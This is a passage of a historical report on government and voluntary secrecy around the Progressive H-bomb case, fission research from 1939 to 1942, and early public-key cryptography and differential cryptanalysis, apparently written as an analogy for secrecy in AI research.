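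Morland and the editors refused to apply for security clearances, which would have limited what they could publish. Their lawyers accepted clearances and could read the secret court filings, but could not discuss them with their clients.

### What each side argued

The government first argued that it made no difference whether Morland's ideas were his own. *'Born Classified'* (Goodale, 1979), a column on the case by an executive of the New York Times Company, quotes the government's briefs. They called the idea that information could be "born classified" unsurprising, since Congress had been creating a government monopoly over the production of nuclear material. That explains why Congress wanted to control uranium and plutonium, but it is a weaker reason for controlling what a journalist works out from an encyclopedia.

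The government's second argument was that public facts can become secret when someone combines them. It conceded that some of Morland's information was already public, but claimed the power to classify such information anyway if, "when drawn together, synthesized and collated", it threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm.

This argument has some merit. A person who has put the right facts together knows something that nobody can look up, and choosing those facts may be most of the work. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Warren (1979) gave the example of the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first atomic explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. Morland's failed sketches also suggest that the combination was not obvious.

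The argument has no clear limit. Goodale pointed out that every invention combines public facts. If combining them is enough to create a secret, a writer cannot stay within the law by using only public sources, because the secret first appears in the writer's own notes. Goodale added that the government could have used the same theory to stop John Aristotle Phillips's student design for an atomic bomb. He treated this as hypothetical, which is a little more evidence that the government never classified Phillips's paper.

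The magazine replied that anyone who looked could already find the material, and that other countries had it or could get it. It also argued that the First Amendment did not allow a court to stop publication in peacetime on the basis of conjecture. The magazine's lawyers said that even if the Act applied, Congress had not authorized prior restraint, and that any such authorization would be unconstitutional.

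The experts disagreed. For the government, Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate in physics, swore that the public literature did not reveal the design concepts in the article. The magazine had affidavits from physicists at the government's Livermore weapons laboratory. *The United States vs. The Progressive*, the magazine's 1979 printing of testimony from both sides, includes a statement that a capable physicist "or even intelligent reporter" could deduce the relevant physics, in a sentence that officials had partly deleted.

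Warren had to decide from written statements alone. The American Civil Liberties Union suggested a panel of independent experts to advise him, but he thought it would only give him more opinions.

### The standard for prior restraint

Two Supreme Court cases set out when the government could overcome the presumption against prior restraint. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Court said that a government at war could stop a newspaper from publishing the sailing dates of transports or the location of troops. In 1971 it refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions about Vietnam. Justice Potter Stewart wrote in that case that a court could block publication only if disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people.

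Warren granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, which would keep the article out of print until a trial. He gave three reasons why the Pentagon Papers case was different:

- The Pentagon Papers were historical, and described events between three and twenty years old.
- The government had not given convincing reasons why publishing them would threaten national security, as opposed to embarrassing the country.
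- Congress had passed a specific statute against disclosing nuclear data. Warren called this the most vital difference.

The judge then compared the two mistakes he might make. Wrongly stopping the magazine would seriously damage press freedom, but that error could be corrected later. Wrongly allowing publication, he wrote, "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He also doubted that readers needed technical details to debate nuclear policy, so he thought the magazine would lose little.

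This reasoning is hard to reconcile with Stewart's test. Warren accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, and that building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people. But he feared that the article "could" help a medium-sized country build one faster. For that to hurt the United States, a foreign government would have to want the bomb, have the means to build it, and save time because of the article. Warren compared publishing the article to publishing troop movements, but an enemy can act on troop movements much sooner, by attacking a troopship within days.

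A better defence of Warren's decision is that Stewart's test requires too much certainty when the possible harm is this large. Most people would accept a delay to a magazine article to avoid even a small chance of nuclear war. But a judge who reasons this way needs some idea of how small the chance is, and Warren had only the conflicting affidavits to estimate it from.

### Reason to believe

The government also had to meet the Act's state-of-mind requirement, and it relied on the weaker version, "reason to believe". Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, said he was "totally convinced" that publication would benefit the country. Warren still found the requirement met. He seems to have asked what the editors should have expected rather than what they believed.

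Warren explained this finding only briefly, mainly by observing that not all the data was publicly available in the same form. He also changed the test slightly. The Act applies when someone has reason to believe that the data *will be used* in a harmful way, while Warren considered whether publication *would injure* the country or give an advantage to another. His version is easier to satisfy because the government does not have to identify a likely user.

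The judge found that officials had warned the editors in early March that the article would help other nations. He did not say that the warning itself gave them reason to believe it would. If a warning were enough, the state-of-mind requirement would give a discoverer little protection, because an official could satisfy it simply by issuing one.

Before issuing the injunction, Warren offered the parties mediation. Two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a senior lawyer would have had ten days to help the parties agree on deletions. The Federation of American Scientists had urged an out-of-court settlement, partly because it expected similar disputes over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA. Press' *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979) reports that the magazine's lawyer refused mediation because the editors considered their First Amendment rights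 non-negotiable.

### What was already public

Alexander DeVolpi, Gerald Marsh, Theodore Postol and George Stanford, four physicists at Argonne National Laboratory, wrote *Born Secret*. The Department of Energy funds Argonne, but the laboratory does not design weapons. Day had sent them the draft for review. They found serious errors in it, along with some ideas that were new to them and seemed plausible. They thought any competent physicist who worked on the problem would probably reach the same ideas.

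Postol then filed two affidavits showing that some concepts in the article were already in public sources, including the encyclopedia article Morland had used. The government turned out to consider those concepts classified. Postol had also warned that his references might lead readers to classified ideas in college textbooks, but the department ignored him.

DeVolpi and his three colleagues concluded that Morland had gathered mostly conceptual information and added some speculation, without any of the measurements needed to make a bomb work. A country would still need a development programme costing billions of dollars. Stanford was at first more concerned than the others. He told Day that the article might remove some of the bomb's mystique and so prompt research that nobody would otherwise have begun.

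Their evidence showed that the ideas were available, but the public literature also contained many wrong ideas, and a reader had no reliable way to tell which were right.

In May, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a secret report on weapons development in 1956 on an open shelf in the Los Alamos library. Officials had declassified it by mistake. A similar report from 1958 had also been available there. In June, both sides agreed that the 1958 report revealed, in the context of weapons, the three concepts that the government had called the essential secret of the hydrogen bomb.

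The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, and he refused on 15 June. In his second opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Warren held that a mistaken declassification does not put a document in the public domain. He could not tell whether foreign agents had read the reports. Recent articles in the *Milwaukee Sentinel* and *Fusion* magazine were certainly public, but he found them too vague and speculative to count. He concluded that only Morland had described all three concepts accurately and in detail.

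This approach makes it very difficult to show that a nuclear secret is already public. The government can call an independent source speculation, and an authoritative source probably came from the government itself, which can say that the release was a mistake. Warren was right that an official report is more useful than a guess in a newspaper. That is a good reason to worry about reports that had been on a library shelf for years, but an injunction against a magazine could not recall any copies visitors had made.

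### Did the lawsuit confirm the secret?

In April 1979 the Argonne scientists wrote to Senator John Glenn, who chaired a subcommittee on nuclear proliferation, to complain that the government itself had leaked information by stating in public affidavits that Morland's description of American weapons was essentially correct, though incomplete. The scientists argued that neither they nor anyone else could have established this from public information. The Department of Energy responded by classifying their letter. The *Daily Californian*, a student newspaper at Berkeley, defied a government order and printed it in June.

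An inaccurate account of the bomb would not threaten national security, so to get an injunction the government had to persuade a judge that the article was broadly accurate. Officials could have confined that argument to sealed filings, but the lawsuit itself would still have suggested that the article contained something worth hiding.

The public confirmation was fairly crude. It did not show which details were right, and most readers could not yet see the article. Morland also says that some of the ideas the government was trying to suppress were wrong.

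The court papers revealed more. In a secret brief in March, one of the magazine's lawyers guessed which three concepts the government considered secret. The department's classification specialist replied the next day with a more accurate list. Morland read censored versions of these papers in September, after the government had dropped the case, and used them with other sources to correct his diagram. *The Progressive* printed his corrections as a full page one month after the article. In the version of his June opinion now in the law reports, Warren also names all three concepts and explains which one mattered most to him.

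The claim that the lawsuit confirmed the secret is mostly right. By suing, the government publicly signaled that Morland was on the right track. The records of the case then helped him write a better account than the one the government had sued to stop.

### Why the restraint failed

The injunction applied to Morland, the magazine and people working for them. It did not stop anyone else from attempting the same puzzle, and the publicity gave many people a reason to try.

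Charles Hansen was a 32-year-old computer programmer in California who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby. He ran a contest to design a hydrogen bomb from public information and sent the entries to the Department of Energy for clearance. The winner would be the first person whose design the department classified. In August 1979 he described his own design in a letter to Senator Charles Percy, partly to show how much an amateur could deduce. He also asked why the government had not prosecuted several prominent scientists who, he claimed, had revealed secrets.

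Hansen had not seen Morland's article, but his letter was not a fully independent rediscovery. For one detail he cited a newspaper report about the document found at Los Alamos. A researcher had been looking for that document because of the lawsuit, so the government's attempt to stop Morland had helped Hansen.

The department classified the letter and got a restraining order against the *Daily Californian*, which had planned to print it. On 16 September the *Madison Press Connection*, which the order did not cover, printed the letter. The *Chicago Tribune* had already told the government it intended to publish parts of it. Officials would have had to seek orders against one newspaper after another, even though the text was already in print.

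The government dropped its case, saying that the Hansen letter had made the secret public. That explanation is not entirely convincing. According to Morland, the letter contained several obvious errors and a very crude drawing. In June, government lawyers had argued that incomplete and speculative articles did not reveal the secret, and they could have argued the same about Hansen's letter.

DeVolpi and colleagues suspected that officials were relieved to have a way out of the case that left the born-secret interpretation intact. DeVolpi and colleagues were not neutral, since they had sided with the magazine, but the timing supports their suspicion because appeal judges had heard the case only days earlier. By then the government was relying on a new argument, that the First Amendment does not protect technical information. This argument had alarmed even newspapers with little sympathy for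 *The Progressive*.

Some people on the other side had also wanted to avoid a final ruling. In March, Goodale had advised against seeking one because he feared that judges would make bad law in a case about the hydrogen bomb.

*The Progressive* published Morland's article unchanged in November 1979. In September 1980, after investigating whether government scientists had leaked secrets to Hansen and others, the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone over the case.

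### What the court decided

Warren's rulings settled less than their tone suggests. He decided that:

- the Act's ban on communicating Restricted Data covers publication in a magazine;
- the ban was not too vague or too broad as applied to Morland's article;
- the government was likely to prove a violation, and the expected harm justified stopping publication until a trial;
- a court could have stopped this article even without the Act, because of the danger.

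The trial never took place. *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, records only that the court dismissed the appeal on 1 October. The Supreme Court had declined to speed up the case and never considered its merits.

So no appeals court has decided whether Congress can make a private person's idea secret from the moment of its creation. Warren did not have to decide the hardest version of that question, because the government already knew how hydrogen bombs worked. A physicist with a new result could argue that her case is different. The courts also left open how far the government can go in classifying combinations of public facts, and whether technical writing deserves less protection than political writing.

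Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, writes that Warren's opinion still provides precedent for judicial decisions on classification. It is precedent only in a weak sense, because a preliminary ruling by one trial judge does not bind other courts. Government lawyers can cite the opinion, and a judge may find it persuasive.

The government has been more cautious with at least one later author. In 2015 the Department of Energy asked Kenneth Ford, a physicist who had worked on the hydrogen bomb, to make extensive changes to his history of the project. The Federation of American Scientists' *H-Bomb History Published Over Government Objections* (2015) explains that the department did not try to force the changes or block the book. News of the disagreement still sent the book to the top of Amazon's physics list.

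## Discoverers who chose secrecy: nuclear fission, 1934 to 1942

Before any American law made nuclear knowledge secret, a few physicists tried to keep it secret themselves. Their first attempt, in 1939, failed within weeks. Their second, in 1940, kept sensitive work on nuclear fission out of American journals well before the United States entered the war.

### Szilard's patent

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany for England, began to worry about nuclear weapons in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission. He had thought of the chain reaction. If a neutron, an uncharged particle from the nucleus of an atom, could make another nucleus release two neutrons, those two could do the same to two more nuclei, and so on, releasing enormous energy.

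Szilard applied for a British patent in 1934. The historian Spencer Weart explains in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that a patent was then the only way a scientist could restrict how others used his work. But an ordinary patent would have published the idea, so Szilard offered it to the government on condition that it stay secret. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the War Office turned him down in October 1935 and the Admiralty accepted in February 1936.

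The patent that the Admiralty was keeping secret was based on a guess. Szilard knew of no element that would behave as he needed, and his examples relied on clusters of neutrons that nobody had observed. In December 1938 he gave up and wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. That month Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, found that neutrons split uranium. Szilard's memoir in *The Intellectual Migration* records that he reinstated the patent by telegram on 26 January 1939.

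He had also proposed a wider arrangement in 1935, in a letter to the head of physics at Oxford. Nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries would share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought his chain reaction was unworkable, which was true of the version he had then, and some suspected that he wanted the patent for money. They also believed that science depended on open criticism and that secrecy would corrupt it.

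### The appeal of 1939

Fission made the idea much more plausible. Everything now depended on whether a uranium nucleus released neutrons when it split, and how many.

Szilard, by then in New York, wanted physicists to keep the answer from Germany. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" When his colleague Isidor Rabi asked him to explain, Fermi said a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Rabi answered that 10% was not remote if they might die of it. Szilard thought he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while he took it to mean taking precautions as if the chain reaction would work.

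On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the main French group, to say that he might later send a cable proposing that nobody publish on the subject. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission research and did not mention secrecy. When no cable came for weeks, Joliot's group assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in mid-March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

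The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia, and then asked the journal to hold them. Fermi disliked the delay but agreed to follow the majority. When he heard about the French paper, he said there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission. He thought Joliot would have to agree to secrecy if the Americans kept withholding their papers, since they could read his results but he could not read theirs.

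At the end of March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist working with Szilard, cabled Paris with a full proposal. Authors would still send papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and the organisers expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. Niels Bohr doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion or that anyone could keep important results from military experts, but he went along with the plan.

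Joliot's group refused. Weart reconstructs their reasons from interviews and letters:

- They expected nuclear power long before a bomb. Nobody had yet seriously considered separating out uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits easily, so they imagined a bomb of many tons.
- Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy with secrecy.
- They doubted that everyone would keep to such an unusual pact, which as far as they knew came from two refugees on the margins of Columbia. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed for their research.
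- They did not believe that manuscripts circulating in four countries would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union, where physicists surely understood the importance of chain reactions anyway.

Their first cable called the plan "very reasonable" but too late, because an American news service had reported neutrons from fission in February. That report was about Richard Roberts's group in Washington, which had seen a different kind of neutron, released seconds after fission and too rare to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard explained this and added that Roberts's group had promised to cooperate, but Joliot still published. The official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (the Smyth Report), attributes his refusal to a single letter in the *Physical Review*, but the French had many other objections, so the letter may have been partly a convenient excuse.

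George Pegram, the head of physics at Columbia, then decided that his own group should publish too, partly because of a mistake. Rabi had found that a physicist in Illinois already knew the Columbia group's findings and concluded that the results had spread, but Szilard had told that physicist after getting a promise of secrecy.

On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments, and both countries then began official research.

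Weart thinks the plan came "within an inch of success". Szilard did nearly get the laboratories he wanted to agree, but it is less clear how long their agreement would have kept Germany ignorant. Although few laboratories could have done the experiment, fission was a German discovery, and *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a history of reactions to it in 1939, describes the possibility of a bomb as common knowledge that year. A pact might have delayed the German programme by some months.

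### The committee of 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. Szilard asked the US government's new uranium committee to act, and suggested that it pay young physicists who gave up a publication, since they had not yet established their reputations. The committee did nothing. In April 1940 an admiral observing one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

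Szilard had already started withholding research. In February he had sent the *Physical Review* a long paper arguing that a reactor made of uranium and carbon would probably work, and had asked the editor not to print it. He then persuaded a graduate student to hold back a thesis. In May Louis Turner of Princeton asked Szilard whether to publish a speculative note predicting that ordinary uranium, bombarded with neutrons in a reactor, would turn into a new element that should also be fissionable. The element was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. He agreed to withhold the note.

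This method depended on authors noticing that their work was sensitive. On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had produced neptunium, the first step on Turner's route to plutonium. They saw no connection with fission. Alarmed British scientists protested, and Quist cites an account that they did so through their embassy.

By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had a better system under way. He had proposed censorship at a meeting of the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academy of Sciences, and became chairman of a subcommittee on uranium. (The Smyth Report dates his proposal to April, Weart to around June.) He wrote to journal editors, who agreed to send him papers they were unsure about publishing. Breit mailed these to the other subcommittee members and told the editors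 what the members had decided. Scientists whose papers were withheld could expect publication later, with the original date and an acknowledgement of their public spirit.

Within weeks, American physicists had stopped publishing sensitive work on fission, but harmless papers still appeared. The arrangement nominally lasted until at least June 1945, although by then most physicists had joined secret war projects and had little to submit.

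The scheme was voluntary, but Weart goes slightly too far in saying the government took no part. Lyman Briggs, who ran the government's uranium committee, also sat on Breit's subcommittee. In May Szilard had told the *Physical Review* that Briggs had asked him to delay his papers, though the two men had agreed on this course.

Authors who withheld papers could not easily publish them later. Szilard had written and withheld his reactor paper before the government funded the work, but when he wanted to publish it in 1946, he checked it against the Army's secret declassification guide and asked an official to examine it.

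### Why the second attempt held

Two attempts are too few to isolate a cause, but the participants left some evidence of their reasons.

The war is the explanation with the most direct support. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory where McMillan worked, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but that "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis". France was collapsing as he wrote. The war had also removed one of the main objections from 1939, that if Americans held back their papers, a rival abroad such as Joliot would publish first.

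Journal editors made the agreement work. Szilard's group had also approached editors in 1939, but only to ask them to delay papers that authors had volunteered to hold back. Under Breit's system, an editor could refer a paper for review even if its author saw nothing sensitive in it, as someone needed to do with the neptunium letter. But editors cooperated largely because of the war, so the effect of their cooperation is hard to separate from the effect of the war itself.

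Breit was dealing with a larger field, so the number of laboratories does not explain the difference in outcome. In early 1939 only Columbia and Paris were doing the crucial experiment, but by January 1940 a review of fission research could cite nearly a hundred papers. However, Breit needed the cooperation of only one country's scientists and journals, while in 1939 a single refusal from abroad was enough to end the plan.

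There is also little evidence that the second group had a stronger shared motive. The French feared Hitler as much as Weisskopf did, but they disagreed with him about how likely a bomb was and whether other scientists would keep their word. By mid-1940 there were better reasons to expect a bomb, but many were in unpublished papers that most American physicists had not seen.

Breit's position probably helped, since he wrote to editors as a member of the National Academy with the backing of a committee. Weart suggests that the French might have taken the 1939 plan more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had proposed it. In a 1975 interview with Weart (*Gregory Breit*), Breit recalled leaving Szilard out of the group he consulted because some people were prejudiced against Szilard.

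### Did the graphite secret matter?

The best-known paper that the Americans withheld was about graphite, a form of carbon. A reactor fuelled with natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbed very few. Szilard asked Fermi to keep the result secret and Fermi lost his temper, but Pegram eventually sided with Szilard.

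In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen tested German graphite and concluded that carbon would not work. The Germans turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart argues that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war, and Quist agrees that it could have altered the German programme significantly.

Park, Herzele and Koeth dispute this account in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024). They recalculated the wartime measurements of neutron absorption, which physicists express in millibarns. Bothe measured how far neutrons travelled through the graphite and calculated an absorption of 9.2 millibarns. To find how much came from impurities, he burned some of the graphite and tested the ash, which accounted for only 1.7. He attributed the other 7.5 to the carbon itself. A colleague had calculated that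 a reactor could not work above 7.8, so even pure carbon looked barely usable.

The correct figure for pure carbon is about 3.2. Bothe had used a wrong value for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons, which made his results about 20% too high. The Americans made the same error. His graphite also contained boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. Much of the boron escaped as the graphite burned, so it was missing from the ash. Fermi encountered the same puzzle that month with American graphite, and Szilard guessed the explanation.

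Fermi's secret figure for carbon was 3.0. Park and colleagues think he reached it partly by mistake, since a repeat measurement in 1942 gave 4.9. Werner Heisenberg, a leading physicist in the German programme, had already predicted 3.0 in 1939. A measurement by Fermi would have carried more weight than this theoretical prediction and might have led Bothe to look for impurities.

Another German physicist found the boron within months anyway. The German army acknowledged this in its February 1942 review but still rejected graphite because it thought making purer carbon was practically impossible. The Americans succeeded by using unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania and hotter furnaces. Germany had lost its supply of American petroleum coke in January 1940 and was desperately short of coke for steel.

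This is a strong argument that Germany could not have built a graphite reactor in 1942, but it does not quite prove that Fermi's paper would have made no difference in 1940. After the war a Siemens manager told Heisenberg that the company could have supplied a small amount of purer graphite that year. That would have been too little for a reactor, but it might have been enough to correct Bothe's measurement.

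Even so, a reactor would have been only a first step. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* summarises the historian Mark Walker's view that Germany had no equivalent of the Manhattan Project because officials and scientists did not expect a bomb in time for the war. Klaus Gottstein, a German physicist, likewise attributes the decision not to pursue such a project to cost and time. The secrecy may have slowed German reactor research, but it probably did not prevent a German bomb.

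Secrecy also hindered the Allies. The British, influenced by French physicists who had escaped to England, continued to think carbon an unlikely moderator, and Fermi's result could have corrected them too. Quist adds that Breit's secretiveness about later research probably helped delay the American bomb.

### Flerov and the missing papers

In 1940 Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak, two Soviet physicists, discovered that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. They reported it in the *Physical Review* and expected a response. Early in 1942 Flerov, by then an air force lieutenant, looked through foreign journals in a university library. He found no response, and almost nothing on fission from the leading American physicists. He concluded that the Americans had made the subject secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb programme.

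Others could have noticed the same thing. *Time* magazine reported the "voluntary censorship" of American scientific journals, and said that the *Physical Review* had so little to print that it now came out monthly instead of twice a month. Breit had carefully avoided mentioning uranium when he described his subcommittee, saying only that it dealt with isotopes. But a specialist like Flerov knew who should have been publishing and on what subjects, and the harmless papers that Breit's reviewers let through were too few to hide the gap.

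The missing papers suggested that capable people thought a bomb was worth pursuing, which was still in doubt in Moscow, but they gave Flerov no information about how to build one. Igor Golovin, a colleague of the physicist who later led the Soviet project, recalled that the lack of any American response helped convince the Soviets that the United States was working on a bomb. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, reproduces his remark. Flerov's letter was probably not decisive, though, because Soviet spies had been sending reports on the British bomb project since the autumn of 1941.

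## Secret mathematics: cryptography from 1970 to 1999

Cryptography, the study of codes and ciphers, is the closest historical case to conceptual AI progress because it needs very little equipment and a discoverer can often write the whole result on a few sheets of paper. Fission research, by contrast, needed uranium, laboratories and eventually factories.

Cryptography also has no born-secret statute, although some accounts wrongly say that the American government applied the doctrine to it. In 1977 Stanford University's lawyer, John Schwartz, had to advise whether its cryptographers could publish. According to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014), only two sets of rules then governed classified information, an executive order and the Atomic Energy Act, and neither seemed to prohibit publication. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects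 American ones, later sought a law like the Atomic Energy Act, which he would hardly have needed if the doctrine already covered ciphers. A 1950 statute makes it a crime to disclose information about codes, but only if an agency has already classified it.

The confusion may come from the NSA's attitude. According to an internal history quoted by Stanford Magazine, the agency "regarded the [Diffie-Hellman] technique as classified", although it accepted that the academics who invented it had seen no secret material.

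### Public-key cryptography

In an ordinary cipher, the sender and the recipient must share a secret key before they can communicate. By the 1960s, distributing these keys had become a problem for the armed forces. James Ellis recalled in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that everyone at Britain's GCHQ thought key distribution was unavoidable. They reasoned that a recipient who knew nothing an eavesdropper didn't know could not read a message that the eavesdropper couldn't.

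Ellis changed his mind after reading a 1944 report from the Bell telephone company. The report proposed that the recipient of a phone call add noise to the line while the other person spoke. An eavesdropper would hear only a jumble, but the recipient would know what noise he had added and could subtract it. The method worked because the recipient took part in the encryption. One night in bed, Ellis asked himself whether this could work for written messages, and within minutes he had a proof that it could in principle.

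The proof uses three enormous look-up tables, which the eavesdropper may also own:

1. The recipient picks a random number, looks it up in the first table, and sends the result to the sender.
2. The sender uses this result and the message to find an entry in the second table, and sends that back.
3. The recipient uses this entry and his original random number to find the message in the third table.

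If the tables are large and random enough, nobody can work backwards to the recipient's number, and without it the third table is useless. Ellis wrote this up in January 1970. The tables would have been too large to build, so somebody still had to find a calculation that behaved like them.

Clifford Cocks found a practical method of public-key encryption in 1973, about six weeks after joining GCHQ. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, he recalls solving the problem at home in an evening, and suggests that it helped not to know how many people had already failed. His method relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is very hard.

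In a toy example, the recipient chooses the primes 3 and 11 and announces their product, 33. To send the message "2", the sender raises 2 to the power 33, divides by 33, and sends the remainder, 8. The recipient raises 8 to the power 7, divides by 33, and gets a remainder of 2, the original message. Only someone who knows the two primes can easily work out that the right power is 7. Anyone can split 33 into 3 and 11, but no known method for ordinary computers is fast enough when the primes are hundreds of digits long.

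Malcolm Williamson, Cocks's colleague and childhood friend, then found a way for two people to create a shared key in public. Both start with the same two public numbers, a base and a modulus. Each person picks a secret number, raises the base to that power, divides by the modulus, and sends the other the remainder. Each then raises the remainder they received to their own secret power and divides by the modulus again. This leaves both with the same remainder, the shared key, which an eavesdropper cannot feasibly calculate.

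Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, presented the general idea of public-key cryptography at a conference in June 1976. That November they published the same way of creating a shared key that Williamson had found. In April 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described the method now known as RSA. Ellis considered the differences between RSA and Cocks's method superficial.

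Diffie and Hellman did not know of the British work, according to the NSA's *Whitfield Diffie*. Their paper also introduced digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message. Ellis's history does not mention signatures, so outsiders had caught up with GCHQ and in one important respect gone further.

GCHQ shared Cocks's idea with its allies but decided, after serious study, that it was too expensive to use on the computers of the time. Cocks was reading *Scientific American* over lunch when he learned that others had discovered the same idea. GCHQ kept secret for another 20 years that it had got there first, while academics who had heard rumours asked Cocks awkward questions. It released the first papers in December 1997, and Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention.

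Accounts still differ on who deserves some of the credit. NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson* says Ellis devised the factoring system, but Ellis credits Cocks. In a lecture reported in Coordinated Science Laboratory's *Nuclear Weapons, Permissive Action Links, and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin said that a former NSA director had claimed the agency had public-key cryptography a decade before Diffie and Hellman, which would put the Americans first. Bellovin noted that the director offered no evidence.

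### Differential cryptanalysis

The other well-documented secret was a way of breaking ciphers. In the early 1970s IBM designed a cipher to protect a bank's cash machines. The government adopted it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, and published the full algorithm, but not the reasons for its design.

DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds. Each round mixes in part of a secret key and then replaces small groups of bits using eight fixed tables. An attacker who knows the message but not the key soon can't follow how the bits change.

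Differential cryptanalysis avoids this problem by comparing two messages encrypted with the same key. The cipher mixes both messages with the same key bits, so the key cancels out of the difference between them. The tables then turn some differences into others more often than expected by chance. For one difference going into the first table, 8 of the 32 possible pairs of inputs produce the same difference coming out. The attacker can work out the key by following a likely chain of differences through the rounds and checking many pairs of messages against it.

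In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, Coppersmith (1994) disclosed that his team at IBM had known about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and had chosen DES's substitution tables to resist it. One of their rules was that, of the 32 pairs of table inputs that differ in a given way, no more than 8 could produce the same output difference.

These precautions worked well. *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (Biham and Shamir, 1993) describes an attack on the full cipher that needed about 140 trillion messages chosen by the attacker, too many to be practical. Biham and Shamir could break an eight-round version in two minutes on a personal computer, and almost any change to the structure of DES made the cipher much weaker.

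The NSA must have known of the technique by the time it discussed the design with IBM, and it may have known earlier. Coppersmith writes that after these discussions "it was decided" not to publish the design criteria, because they would reveal the technique and weaken America's lead in cryptography. He does not say who decided. An encyclopedia entry hosted by SolarSPELL cites the journalist Steven Levy's account that the NSA asked IBM to keep quiet. Biham and Shamir write that the team "had to" keep the secret. None of these sources mentions a secrecy order, so IBM seems to have withheld the criteria voluntarily, though it had good reasons to keep good relations with the NSA.

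Because of the silence, many people suspected that the designers of DES had hidden a weakness in it, when they were actually hiding a strength. Designers elsewhere also built ciphers without knowing which attacks they had to resist. The first version of FEAL, from the Japanese telephone company NTT, was broken by an attack that needed at most 10,000 chosen messages. Weak foreign ciphers may have been a benefit to the NSA.

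The intervals between secret discovery and open publication vary widely:

| Idea | Secret discovery | Open publication | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle of public-key cryptography | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| Encryption with large primes (RSA) | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| Creating a shared key in public | Written up August 1976 | November 1976 | 3 months or more |
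| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 or earlier | 1990 | About 16 years |

The third interval is uncertain because Ellis says Williamson wrote up the idea "much later than he thought of it". The idea followed a clumsier scheme that Williamson described in January 1974, so the true interval is probably less than three years. In the last case, outsiders were close before 1990. Biham and Shamir had been working on the method since 1988, and Bert den Boer used some of its ideas against the FEAL cipher that year.

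### The letter of 1977

The NSA had not expected to share the field of cryptography. Johnson (1998), in *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, an internal history, explains that serious cryptography had long required resources that only governments had. By the mid-1970s that was no longer true, and businesses had started to need ciphers for their computers.

In July 1977 J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers. He warned that the institute might be breaking the rules on exporting weapons, which also covered cryptography. He suggested that publishing a paper, or presenting one where foreigners could hear it, might count as an export. Reporters at *Science* found out that Meyer worked for the NSA. The agency said he had written on his own initiative.

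Hellman had already tried to avoid a conflict by asking the NSA which areas of research he should stay away from, but its staff would not tell him. The editor Jerome Luntz had faced the same problem with nuclear secrets in 1954.

Schwartz considered the export law the only serious threat to Hellman and doubted that a prosecution would survive a First Amendment challenge. He added that Stanford would defend Hellman in court but could not go to jail for him. Two of Hellman's students had planned to present their work at an IEEE symposium that October. On Schwartz's advice, they stood on the stage in silence while Hellman, who had tenure, gave their talks.

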